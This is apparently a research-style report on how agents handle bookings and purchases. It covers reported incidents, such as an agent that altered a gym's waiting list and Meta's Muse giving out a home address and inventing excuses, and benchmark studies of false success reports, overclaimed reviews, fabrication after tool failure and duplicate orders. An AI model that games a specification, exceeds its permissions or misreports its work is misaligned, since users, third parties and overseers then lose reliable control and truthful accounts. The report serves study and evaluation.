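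Accounts differ on what Andrew asked the agent to do. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked it to move him up the list. The Next Web reports that he asked whether it could, and learned that it had already tried. Neither reports that he asked it to remove anyone.

According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the agent openly told its user what it had done and that he had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to put back the person it had displaced, it said it couldn't. Engadget got no response from Anthropic or the developer of the booking software.

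So an agent can accurately report a result that it should never have obtained. The result may also not last. The gym's software accepted the changes, but the gym had rules against booking so far ahead and presumably never agreed to let one customer remove another. It could reasonably cancel the bookings once it found out. If an agent got a concert ticket this way for the weekend trip, the user might receive a working reference and still lose the seat before the concert.

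Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) published a notice about the case the day after the first report. The agency describes the behaviour as specification gaming, in which a system achieves a stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the person wanted. It advises people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other users.

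### A buyer at the door

Approval helps only if the user understands what it covers. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address. The buyer arrived that night with his wife and daughter and messaged to say he was there. Muse replied "Yep I'm here!", but nobody came out. The buyer left after 20 minutes. An hour later Muse apologised, saying that Robb had been "tied up".

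Muse wrote all of this without Robb's knowledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The agent made a commitment on Robb's behalf that only he could keep. It also told the buyer that Robb was at home and later gave a reason why he hadn't appeared, apparently making up both.

Early coverage left open whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) described the case while Meta was still investigating. After talking to Meta, Robb said that he had chosen "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time", expecting that Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer. Meta interpreted that choice as letting Muse answer all his Marketplace messages using the information he had given it, including the address.

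Even if Meta's interpretation is right and Muse had the authority to agree to a pickup, the sale would still have failed because nobody told Robb that he had to be at home. An agent that can make commitments for a user also needs to tell the user about them.

Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Robb and the buyer eventually made amends. Robb said that Meta had promised to make the permission clearer. He told Muse to stop giving out his address, then had friends test it. He said it still gave the address to five of them.

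### What incident reports cannot show

These cases show that certain failures can happen, but not how often, because nobody publishes a count of the orders that went well. The available figures measure other things. Buy for Me grew from 65,000 products at launch to more than 500,000 by November 2025, according to eWEEK's *Amazon’s AI Shopping Tool Faces Retailer Backlash Over Website Scraping*, but those are products on offer, and some may never have sold. Chua's survey drew responses from 145 brands that believed Amazon had listed their goods without consent. It doesn't show how many of their orders failed, and brands with a complaint had more reason to answer. The Guardian's figure of 3 million downloads for Muse doesn't show how many sales or bookings it handled.

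Agents also had successes. Stewart shipped some of her Buy for Me orders without noticing anything odd. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026), another stationery seller, Sarah Burzio, was at first pleased to have the extra customers, and the complaints came later. In November 2026 the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs that his agent had added to a grocery order for no apparent reason. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he called it the first time an AI model's hallucination had had a real-world consequence for him. Presumably he had used such tools many times before without a newsworthy problem.

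Other failures go unreported because nobody recognises them. A Revolut customer who stayed to avoid a fee that didn't exist would have had no reason to complain. Failures are also more likely to become public when the customer has an audience. Robb and Fisk Bennett make online content for a living or alongside other work, Chua's video about Amazon drew nearly 16,000 likes, and Smith posted about his eggs on X. If someone with no following had lost a hotel room in the same way, the complaint might have gone no further than customer support.

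These gaps carry over into incident databases. According to the AI Incident Database, the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, automatically collects and classifies incidents from news sources. A rise in its totals could therefore come from more failures, more people using agents or more interest from journalists. Its entry on the gym, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*, includes an AI-generated summary and an AI-generated explanation of why the case counts as an incident. The title names Claude but not OpenClaw, and mentions a cancelled reservation where ASD describes a place on a waiting list. Someone counting incidents by product or type of harm could easily misclassify this one.

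Even a well-reported case may leave the cause uncertain, since much of the evidence about why an agent acted comes from asking the agent. Smith's agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. When he pointed out that the list had no such line, it said instead that it had added the eggs for no reason. Muse told Robb that it had wrongly treated his pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission to share the address. That is plausible and fits what Meta told him, but Muse's account alone wouldn't establish it. A record of the agent's tool calls and its permissions at the time would be much better evidence.

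Deployers are best placed to have such records and to know how many orders their agents place. Meta's David Singleton said publicly that when the company looked into similar reports, it "consistently" found that Muse was following instructions and had asked for permission. Outsiders can't check this without the records. Even complete logs would miss some failures, because a log may end when the shop accepts the order or the buyer receives the address. It won't show whether the parcel arrived or whether anyone came to the door unless somebody reports back.

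## How often do agents report a success that did not happen?

In a sample of nearly 10,000 simulated customer-service conversations, about 6% ended in a false success, meaning that the agent reported completing an action but the records showed otherwise. Among only the conversations where the agent failed its task, the share was about 36%. These rates come from benchmarks, where researchers know how many tasks the agent attempted and can check the simulated airline's or shop's database for the booking the agent says it made. Incident reports can't give a rate because they leave out the orders that went well.

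### Comparing the claim with the database

Both figures come from tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service at an airline, a shop and a telecom provider. A simulated customer makes a request, such as a flight change or a refund, and the agent responds using tools that read and alter the company's records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the records with the final state the task required. It awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the agent told the customer.

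*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) collected 9,876 of these runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard. They came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 had failed. Advani searched the closing message of each failed run for set phrases. "Successfully" and "all set" count as claims of completion, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counts as an honest failure. A failed run with only claims of completion is a false success. In one example, an airline agent tells the customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of this.

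Phrase matching is crude, though it agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failed runs. Because the score covers the whole task, a true report of a wrong action could also count as a false success. For example, if an agent cancels a flight against the airline's rules and truthfully reports the cancellation, the run fails and the message contains a completion phrase. Advani gives no count of such cases.

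The last column of this table follows from Advani's counts.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% (616 runs) |

A traveller who has just read "your hotel is booked" would instead want to know how often such messages are false. Advani didn't label the closing messages of successful runs, but the counts allow an estimate. If every successful airline and retail run ended with a claim of completion, about 12% of the claims in those two domains were false. The share was higher if some successful runs ended without one.

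Individual models varied widely around these averages. Only 13% of GPT-5.2's failures were false successes, compared with 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. All eight models now have successors, so the exact rates are out of date.

The tau2-bench benchmark also leaves out the third party. Its airline agent writes directly to the records of the airline, which both deploys the agent and supplies the flights. A traveller's agent depends on a separate business, so it has more opportunities to be wrong, but tau2-bench doesn't measure how much more often it would be wrong.

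Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Software tests check what changed in the apps' databases. The agent records either "success" or "fail" when it finishes, so Advani did not need to match phrases. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status.

That percentage covers only two of the four agent designs. The other two never recorded a failure, so their "success" was uninformative and Advani excluded them, along with runs that stopped without any status. In the two remaining designs, agents recorded "success" 2,014 times and were wrong about 71% of the time. The agents ran on old models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which failed most of their tasks and so had many more failures to misreport. AppWorld is good evidence that false success isn't an artefact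 of phrase matching, but we can't infer much from it about how often a current agent reports false success.

In the simulated Amazon shopping app, 65.2% of failures were false successes, the lowest share of any app, compared with 94.5% in Spotify. Advani suggests that a missing order is harder to hide than a missing result in a task that mostly involves reading.

### AI judges and simple detectors

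Advani tested whether a second language model could catch false successes by reading each conversation. The test used five such judges, with several sets of instructions, on 295 tau2-bench runs. The best AUROC was 0.64. AUROC here is the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. Giving the judges the benchmark's own description of what the agent should have done didn't help.

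Advani's explanation is that confident closing language misleads the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points less likely to have failed than runs where the agent admitted failure. Closing language probably explains some of the judges' errors, but it can't explain all of them. Deleting the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. AppWorld runs have no closing message, and the best judge still scored only 0.54 at telling false successes from honest failures. Advani found that the judges in those runs took a long series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished the job.

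Much simpler classifiers did better than the judges. Advani trained them on labelled runs, using little more than the frequency of words and word pairs, and they scored about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks held out from training. On AppWorld, classifiers that used the sequence of actions instead scored 0.95. Reviewers who could check only a tenth of the tau2-bench conversations would see 72% of the false successes if they used the classifier to choose which ones to read, and 13% if they used the best judge. Half of the conversations chosen with the classifier would be fine.

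The comparison somewhat favoured the classifiers, which were trained on labelled examples, while the judges were given none and included models as old as GPT-4o. The classifiers also learn how false success usually looks in one line of business. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, their scores fell to 0.69 or lower. Neither tool looks anything up, so a classifier can help a travel company choose which bookings to check, but a person or another system still has to query the hotel's records. Advani likewise recommends direct checks where the stakes are high.

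### When a failed tool returns "ok"

Sometimes an agent reports a success because nothing it received indicated that the action had failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) isolated this situation using 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as the status of flight NX-1266 or the balance of a bank account, that only a tool could answer. The model had to call the tool, which always returned something useless.

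Two of the eight kinds of useless result carried an error status. The other six carried the status "ok", although the value was missing, damaged or out of date. The main analysis uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and covers the 688 questions that the tool was supposed to be able to answer. Sethi and colleagues call a reply dishonest, regardless of intent, if it presents a value the result can't support without warning the user, or if it refuses and blames an invented rule or limitation.

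| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Reply without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Redacted value | ok | 45.3% |

The overall rate was 14.10%. As with tau2-bench, this is a share of failures, since every tool call in the experiment failed.

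The 45.3% looks worse than it is because a model that repeats the placeholder as if it were the answer ("your balance is [REDACTED]") gets the same label as one that invents a balance. A traveller will notice that something is wrong with a booking reference of "[REDACTED]", but might not notice an invented one until the front desk can't find it.

The questions also asked for information, not action. But a reservation system can mislead an agent in the same way when it answers a booking request with "ok" and an empty booking reference, which may mean only that it received the request.

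Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts that ship with nine popular frameworks for building agents and found that none included instructions for handling a tool failure. They then added an instruction requiring the model to begin its reply with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, using FAILED for errors, blanks, placeholders and unreadable text. Dishonest replies fell from 97 of 688 questions (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%).

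Telling the model to verify the result, without offering it a FAILED option, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. The status line also worked less well inside the frameworks' own prompts. In tests on the half of the domains that the researchers held back, it cut the rate from 28.29% to 6.09% for CrewAI and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents, two of the nine frameworks.

Ordinary software can also read the line and hold back any reply that says FAILED or omits the line. More than 99% of replies marked FAILED contained an honest report, while nearly half of the replies without the line contained fabrications.

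However, no tool in the experiment ever worked, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a model would label a good answer FAILED. This matters for bookings because an agent that wrongly told a traveller that the hotel order had failed could cause a second, nonrefundable booking.

### Unfinished work reported as finished

Agents overstate what they did even when every tool works. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models collections of files to review, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service. Each collection was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers used neutral prompts and asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. They then compared its final report with a log of what it had opened, counting a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached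 the model.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the omission in 213, and admitted it in 152. Counting both false claims and silence as misleading, agents misled users in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or about 55% of all runs. Every model's reports were misleading in more than half of its incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

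Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file.

In another 1,200 runs on six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade the use of subagents, which are other agents that the main one directs. Requiring subagents produced more complete reviews but did not make the agents more honest about the incomplete ones. The agents concealed the gap in 83% to 100% of the incomplete delegated reviews, depending on the model. An agent that gave the flight, hotel and concert to three subagents might similarly pass on three reports of "done" without checking any of them. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model can relay subagents' claims unverified, as Smyth and colleagues note.

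These rates shouldn't be applied to bookings. Smyth and colleagues built only five scenarios, and made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An agent is also much less likely to lose track of the three bookings for a weekend trip than of a large folder of files.

### What developers report about newer models

The models in these studies date from mid-2026 at the latest. For newer models, much of the evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model and what risks they found.

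OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test for misleading final reports in coding tasks, including false claims of completed actions, verification or continuing background work. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, which required a web search but provided no working search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage it in its products. The ratios suggest a real improvement, but they don't show how often a user of GPT-6 Astra will receive a false report.

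A small outside test supports the same conclusion. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which has models write code to control a robot, Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus did so in 13 of 38 with one set of supporting software and in 11 of 41 with another.

In a similar test, Anthropic asked models to summarise coding sessions in which tests had failed and features were missing, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, against 4.6% for Fable 5. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, however, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs. One plausible reason is that the session record shows a failed test, but nothing in it draws attention to a file the agent never opened. If so, an agent that does well on the first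 kind of test could still mislead a traveller because it never noticed that the hotel hadn't replied.

Progress since then is unclear. In late September, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had dropped the model because it didn't meet safety standards. The deceptive behaviour may or may not have included false claims of completion. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has a section called "Blocker Deception". A blog post, *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026), repeats a news report that OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures, but doesn't name the comparison model. This evidence is too limited to establish a reversal.

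Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model went along more often than other recent Claude models when a deployer instructed it to assert things it knew to be false. This doesn't measure how often agents report false successes, but a hotel platform that told its agent to describe every pending room as confirmed would be giving that kind of instruction.

### What causes false success

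Of the explanations for false success reports, hidden errors have the best experimental support. When Sethi and colleagues changed what the tool returned but kept the prompt and the kinds of question constant, dishonest replies rose from none to nearly half in the worst case. This suggests a remedy that doesn't involve the model. A deployer can write software that checks each supplier's reply and converts an "ok" with no booking reference into an explicit error before the agent sees it.

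But better error messages won't help when each step works and the task still fails. In *RUIBench* (2026), coding agents operated robots, and telling them which individual actions had failed reduced the share of failed attempts ending in a claim of completion only from 87.5% to 81.2%. An agent can submit a hotel form and pay by card without an error, yet book a room in the wrong Naples. There was no error in the file reviews either. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming, with 56 claims in which the agent inferred from a completed step or a narrow test that the whole thing would work.

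Prompts that demand an answer make dishonest replies more common, though by less than one might expect. When Sethi and colleagues told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.10% of replies were dishonest, compared with 10.17% without that instruction and 12.06% with a more forceful version of it. The original instruction also increased fabrication in all three other models they tested, by 6 to 17 percentage points. The status line worked even though the prompt still demanded an answer, so the larger problem seems to be that the model has no approved way to say that it failed.

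Smyth and colleagues suspect that the habit starts in training. If the system that scores a model's work can't distinguish a finished task from a convincing report of one, it rewards both. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which the tool rejected the same delivery. One agent apologised and the other said it had delivered the files, but both later completed the task and received the same full reward. OpenAI blamed this kind of scoring for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. The training explanation fits the evidence, but Smyth and colleagues didn't test it directly.

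*RUIBench* gives some support to the remaining explanation, that nobody else checks. Most of the false claims came from agents that hadn't looked at the scene again before declaring the task complete. A fresh AI judge, shown only the last images the agent had already received, recognised 70% of one agent's false claims and 81% of another's. This judge did far better than Advani's, perhaps because it looked at the outcome itself rather than a conversation about it.

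Telecom seems to offer stronger support for the idea that agents report fewer false successes when the customer can check the result. In that part of tau2-bench, the customer can also act on the system and see its state, and false successes made up 3% of failures, compared with 45% to 47% elsewhere. Advani rightly treats this as a hypothesis. It rests on one domain and 15 false successes, and fixing a phone differs from refunding an order in many ways besides who can check the result. Telecom agents also failed about half as often, 11% of the time against 22%, so their failures may have been of a different kind. Many may have ended in a transfer to a human, which counts as honest.

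A customer who can see the phone's state can also say "it still doesn't work" halfway through, which gives the agent an error signal before it makes its final claim. The low rate could therefore be another effect of visible errors, with independent checking contributing little. A traveller arranging a weekend away is more like the airline customer, with nothing to try out until the trip begins. To separate the two explanations, researchers could run the same airline tasks with a customer who sees the reservation throughout, one who sees it only after the agent has reported back, and one who never sees it.

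## What should an agent do when it cannot tell whether the supplier acted?

An agent that doesn't know whether a hotel accepted its order should try to find out before ordering again. Repeating the order is safe only if the hotel's system will detect the duplicate and ignore it, and many systems don't. Looking up the order may not show whether the hotel accepted it. Sometimes the best the agent can do is stop and tell the user that the outcome is still unknown.

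### How a booking can succeed while its reply gets lost

A dropped connection can lose the agent's order before the hotel receives it, or lose the hotel's confirmation after it has made the booking. In both cases, the agent's software receives no reply within a set time and reports a timeout, so the agent can't tell from the timeout whether the booking exists.

The hotel's system may also still be processing the order, perhaps while waiting for the bank, and the booking then appears a minute or an hour after the agent gave up. A server error can be just as ambiguous, since a system can save a booking and then crash before it replies.

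*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents in these situations with a benchmark called LIMBO. The agents did office tasks, such as billing customers, through six simulated services that sometimes failed, while a hidden ledger recorded what each service had actually done. Li compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether a timed-out request had gone through. The agent's next action was the same in 87% of pairs, about as often as in repeated runs of an identical situation (82%), so the agents evidently had no hidden clue to the request's outcome.

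### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose the agent ordered a nonrefundable room for 200 euros, there is a 60% chance that the hotel booked it, and having no room that night would cost the user 250 euros.

| Choice | If the hotel booked it (60%) | If it didn't (40%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order again without checking | The user pays 200 euros for a spare room | The user gets the room | 120 euros |
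| Stop | The user has the room | The user loses 250 euros | 100 euros |
| Check reliably, then decide | The user has the room | The agent orders again | The cost of the check |

With a 60% chance of a booking, stopping is slightly better than ordering again. If the chance were below about 56%, ordering again would be better, and an agent rarely knows this probability well enough to rely on such a small difference. A reliable check avoids the problem. Here it would be worth making at any price below 100 euros, and most lookups cost almost nothing.

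### Why "no booking found" is weak evidence

The agent can check the hotel's system for a booking with the right name and dates. If it finds one, it knows the hotel made the reservation.

Finding no record of an order is much less informative than finding one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) lists three situations that fit an empty result: the order failed permanently, it is still being processed, or it succeeded but isn't in the list yet. The third can happen because many systems take a while to show new records, a lag known as the visibility delay. A second order is safe only if the first has failed permanently.

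In the example, suppose the lookup would show an existing booking nine times out of ten. An empty result then lowers the chance that the hotel made the booking from 60% to 13%, and ordering again becomes a reasonable risk. If the lookup would miss half of existing bookings because some orders are still being processed, an empty result lowers the chance only to 43%. Ordering again is still better than stopping, but the expected loss for the whole plan is 60 euros instead of 12.

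Li proved that checking alone can't remove this risk. Until a delayed order succeeds, every lookup gives the same result as if the order had failed for good. To be sure of getting the room when an order has failed, an agent must order again at some point. It will also order again if the original order is still in progress at that point, and the user will have two rooms when both succeed. The proof assumes that nobody knows how long an order can stay in progress and that the hotel can't recognise repeated orders.

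When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models in LIMBO repeated the action in just 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56% of runs, because they checked too early and trusted the result.

Having a lookup made duplicates more common. When a request had taken effect despite a fault, these models duplicated about 30% of the actions they could look up and 13% of those they couldn't. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator. The operator always knew the truth, which made the 13% lower than it would be with an operator who could be wrong. Still, the agents clearly trusted empty lookup results too much.

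### How long to wait

Waiting before looking up an order makes an empty result more convincing if the agent knows how long to wait. Suppose a hotel's system finishes or drops every order within two minutes, and its list of orders can be up to three minutes out of date. A lookup five minutes after the agent sent the order would then be reliable.

Agents in LIMBO often got this sum wrong. In the basic test, delayed requests took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent them. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the request still created a duplicate. Nearly all had waited for the documented visibility delay, but they counted from the error and didn't allow for the time the request itself might take.

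When software enforced a sufficient wait, 99% of runs ended with every action done exactly once. But when Li varied the delay from 40 seconds to two hours, software that allowed a full hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, which took 50 simulated minutes on average. Li says few suppliers publish a limit on how long an order can take, so an agent booking a real hotel would often have to guess how long to wait.

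### Retrying with an idempotency key

An idempotency key is a label that the agent's software sends with an order so that a supplier that supports such keys carries out the order only once, even if it receives several copies. If the hotel's system receives a second order with the same key and the same details, it returns the original booking instead of making another. This works even if the first order is still in progress. The key also helps when the network delivers a single order twice, which the agent can't catch by checking after errors because it never sees one.

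The protection has conditions:

- The first order must carry the key. Adding one to the retry does nothing about an earlier order that had none.
- The retry must use the same key with the same details. A changed key looks like a new order.
- The supplier must still remember the key. In the scenario that Liu and colleagues used, it did so for 24 hours.

The key also prevents duplicates only in systems its recipient controls. A key sent to a payment company can prevent a second charge, but it won't stop the hotel from reserving a second room.

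When Li let every service in LIMBO that needed keys accept them, agents attached one in 98% of runs with a fault, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key for the retry, in one case by appending "-retry1".

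A model can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key for a timed-out request along with an irrelevant one. Luna retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the irrelevant key was labelled a "candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labelled an "alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, used the correct key every time. The test covered four software tasks and a few chosen phrases, so it can't show how often models make this mistake in practice. The software around the model can easily prevent it by storing the key and attaching it to every retry, so that the model never has to choose.

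Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if a valid key protects it or the evidence shows that the first request has not taken effect and will not do so later. This is stricter than the calculation in euros, which would allow a retry with a 13% chance of booking a spare room. The strict rule seems the better default when an agent is spending someone else's money based on a guessed probability. But a user who badly needs the room might accept that risk, and the agent can offer them the choice.

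### Asking the supplier and telling the user

If there is no key and the lookup is inconclusive, the agent can contact the hotel. The receptionist may be looking at the same out-of-date list, so asking whether a booking exists could be just as inconclusive. It would be more useful to ask the hotel to find the order and either confirm it or make sure it can't go through later, since either would settle the outcome.

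The agent should tell the user about the uncertainty while it lasts. Agents in LIMBO often failed to do this. In 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action, they reported the task as completed, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. A traveller who received such a report would have no reason to look for a second charge.

The message needs enough detail for someone to take over. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends passing on the requests made, their known effects, what remains unresolved, the work left to do, the permitted next steps and the resources already used. For the hotel, the message would include the time of the order, the amount, any key or request number, and a warning not to book the room again yet. The user may also have evidence that the agent lacks, such as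 a confirmation email.

An agent that cannot confirm an outcome should report it as unknown, even if the booking later turns out to be fine. In one case that Zhu and colleagues simulated, the action had succeeded but the service offered no way to confirm it. Their system left the outcome unresolved, which was correct given the information it had.

### Why trying another hotel can produce two bookings

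After a definite failure, such as "sold out", an agent can safely try another hotel or booking platform. After a timeout, switching is riskier than retrying with the first supplier, because the second has no record of the original order and can't use the first supplier's idempotency key to detect a duplicate. If the original booking went through, the user now has two rooms, and neither supplier's records show a problem.

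In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested two policies using scripted requests and simulated suppliers. When a supplier had acted but its reply was missing or unusable, trying the next supplier after every error produced duplicates at two suppliers in all 150 tests. The more cautious policy, switching only after a definite failure, produced none.

In 50 other tests, the supplier timed out without having acted. The policy of always switching completed all 50 safely, while the cautious policy completed none straight away. No policy can combine the advantages of the two when a timeout is the only information available. The tests involved no language model, so they show what the rules do but not how often agents follow them.

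The agent's software also has to keep a record of which supplier it tried. Waghmare and Sufi shut their program down after a supplier had acted but before it replied, then restarted it with a different supplier first in line. The program ordered from the new supplier every time if it had kept its records only in memory, but went back to the original if it had saved them to disk.

If the user can't wait, the agent could book a backup room with free cancellation. The main risk would be missing the cancellation deadline. Cancelling gets harder if other parts of the trip depend on the room.

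### How often agents check

In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents find out what happened when an easy, reliable check is available. In one task, an agent arranges a conference trip. When it first tries to book the outbound train, the booking system replies only that the request has been submitted and the result isn't confirmed yet. The ticket exists in one of the task's two versions but not the other, and the agent can find out by listing the traveller's bookings. Without checking, it risks leaving the traveller with two tickets if it books again, or none if it does nothing.

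Fifteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each tried twelve tasks like this.

| Situation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No ambiguous reply | 70 of 180 |
| Ambiguous reply, and the operation had taken effect | 67 of 180 |
| Ambiguous reply, and it had not taken effect | 14 of 180 |

The similar figures in the first two rows are weak evidence of good judgment, because an agent that ignores the ambiguity can also succeed when the operation has worked. Agents received an ambiguous reply in 310 runs. In 235 of those, they neither successfully checked the relevant operation nor successfully retried it, but they still submitted their work as finished in 214 of the 235. Across the 235 runs, agents completed 52 of 119 tasks when the operation had taken effect and none of 116 when it hadn't.

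The two strongest models each completed 11 of the 12 tasks when there was no ambiguity, but only 11 and 12 of the 24 runs when there was, roughly what they would have scored by always assuming that the operation had worked. Each model ran each version only once, and Zhu and colleagues split the results this way after collecting them, so small differences mean little, though the gap between 67 and 14 is not small.

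These models could run on a single computer, and many struggled even without ambiguity. Stronger models did better in a test from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026). A simulated app responded to actions such as payments with a server error, whether or not they had gone through. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of tasks without this fault and 96.2% with it, and GPT-6 Astra's score didn't fall. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 83.1% to 64.4%. On average, the 16 models tested lost 21.8% of the tasks they could otherwise complete.

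Many of the errors did no damage because the app refused the repeated request. This happened in 51.2% of the runs where agents mishandled the fault, while 41.3% produced a duplicate. A hotel's system that rejects a second booking for the same guest and dates would similarly stop a careless agent from booking twice.

The strength of the models may not fully explain the difference between the two benchmarks. The reply an agent receives may also affect whether it checks, because "submitted" sounds like success and a server error sounds like a problem. Neither group tested both replies on the same models.

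### Whether the model or the supplier's system matters more

Li examined whether duplicates depend mainly on the model, the software around it or what the service's interface guarantees, which Li calls the tool contract. The contract covers things such as whether the service accepts keys and how up to date its lookup is. Which of the three mattered most depended on whether an immediate lookup could show what had happened.

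| Source of the variation in duplicates | A lookup can settle it | A lookup can't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Kind of fault | 18% | 10% |

These are shares of the variation that Li's statistical analysis could explain, and they depend on which models and services were tested. In a separate experiment using only strong models, the model's share in the middle column fell to 39%. The broad pattern is still convincing because it matches the proof. A better model can learn to check for a booking before it retries, but checking can't reveal a booking that hasn't happened yet.

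The surrounding software accounted for at most 3%. Li compared three commercial or open agent programs with a minimal one, and all four produced duplicates at similar rates. But when Li added a layer that automatically repeated failed requests without telling the model, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Many ordinary programs retry this way by default, so a deployer could cause double bookings before the model has made any decision.

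Li's tasks ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, the share of runs with duplicates rose from 12% to 22% when a lookup could show whether the supplier had acted, mostly among weaker models, and from 58% to 71% when the request was still in progress. People asking for a trip don't usually include this instruction, so the deployer should put it in the agent's standing instructions.

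### What recovery software can add

A deployer can also build the check into the software. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a layer that looks up the result after an unclear reply and repeats the action only if the lookup shows that it didn't happen. At the highest fault level, duplicates fell from 72% to 20% of runs in a task that involved sending a customer exactly one welcome message, and from 76% to 20% in another task. Success in the first task rose from 64% to 100%.

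The comparison favoured the new software because Mansoor and colleagues had told the unassisted agent to retry without checking. They also used one small model, two simulated tasks and 25 runs per setting. In a separate run, checking without ever retrying produced slightly fewer duplicates than checking and then retrying (20% against 28%), which suggests most of the benefit came from checking.

Li tried a similar layer on four newer models and found almost no benefit for the three strongest, which were already checking. A fuller version raised the weakest model's success rate from 59% to 76%, but it made GPT-6 Sol worse at handling requests still in progress. Sol was told that the software would verify before any retry. It then asked the human operator for help less often, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

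Zhu and colleagues' work on evidence-guided recovery goes beyond checking. Their software tracks every situation that fits the evidence so far and blocks any action that could do new harm in any of them. With only this protection and a description of the evidence, two small models completed 9 of 58 test cases in a way the evidence could confirm. They spent most of their attempts proposing unsafe actions, which the software rejected. When a planning program also recommended the next step, they completed 30.

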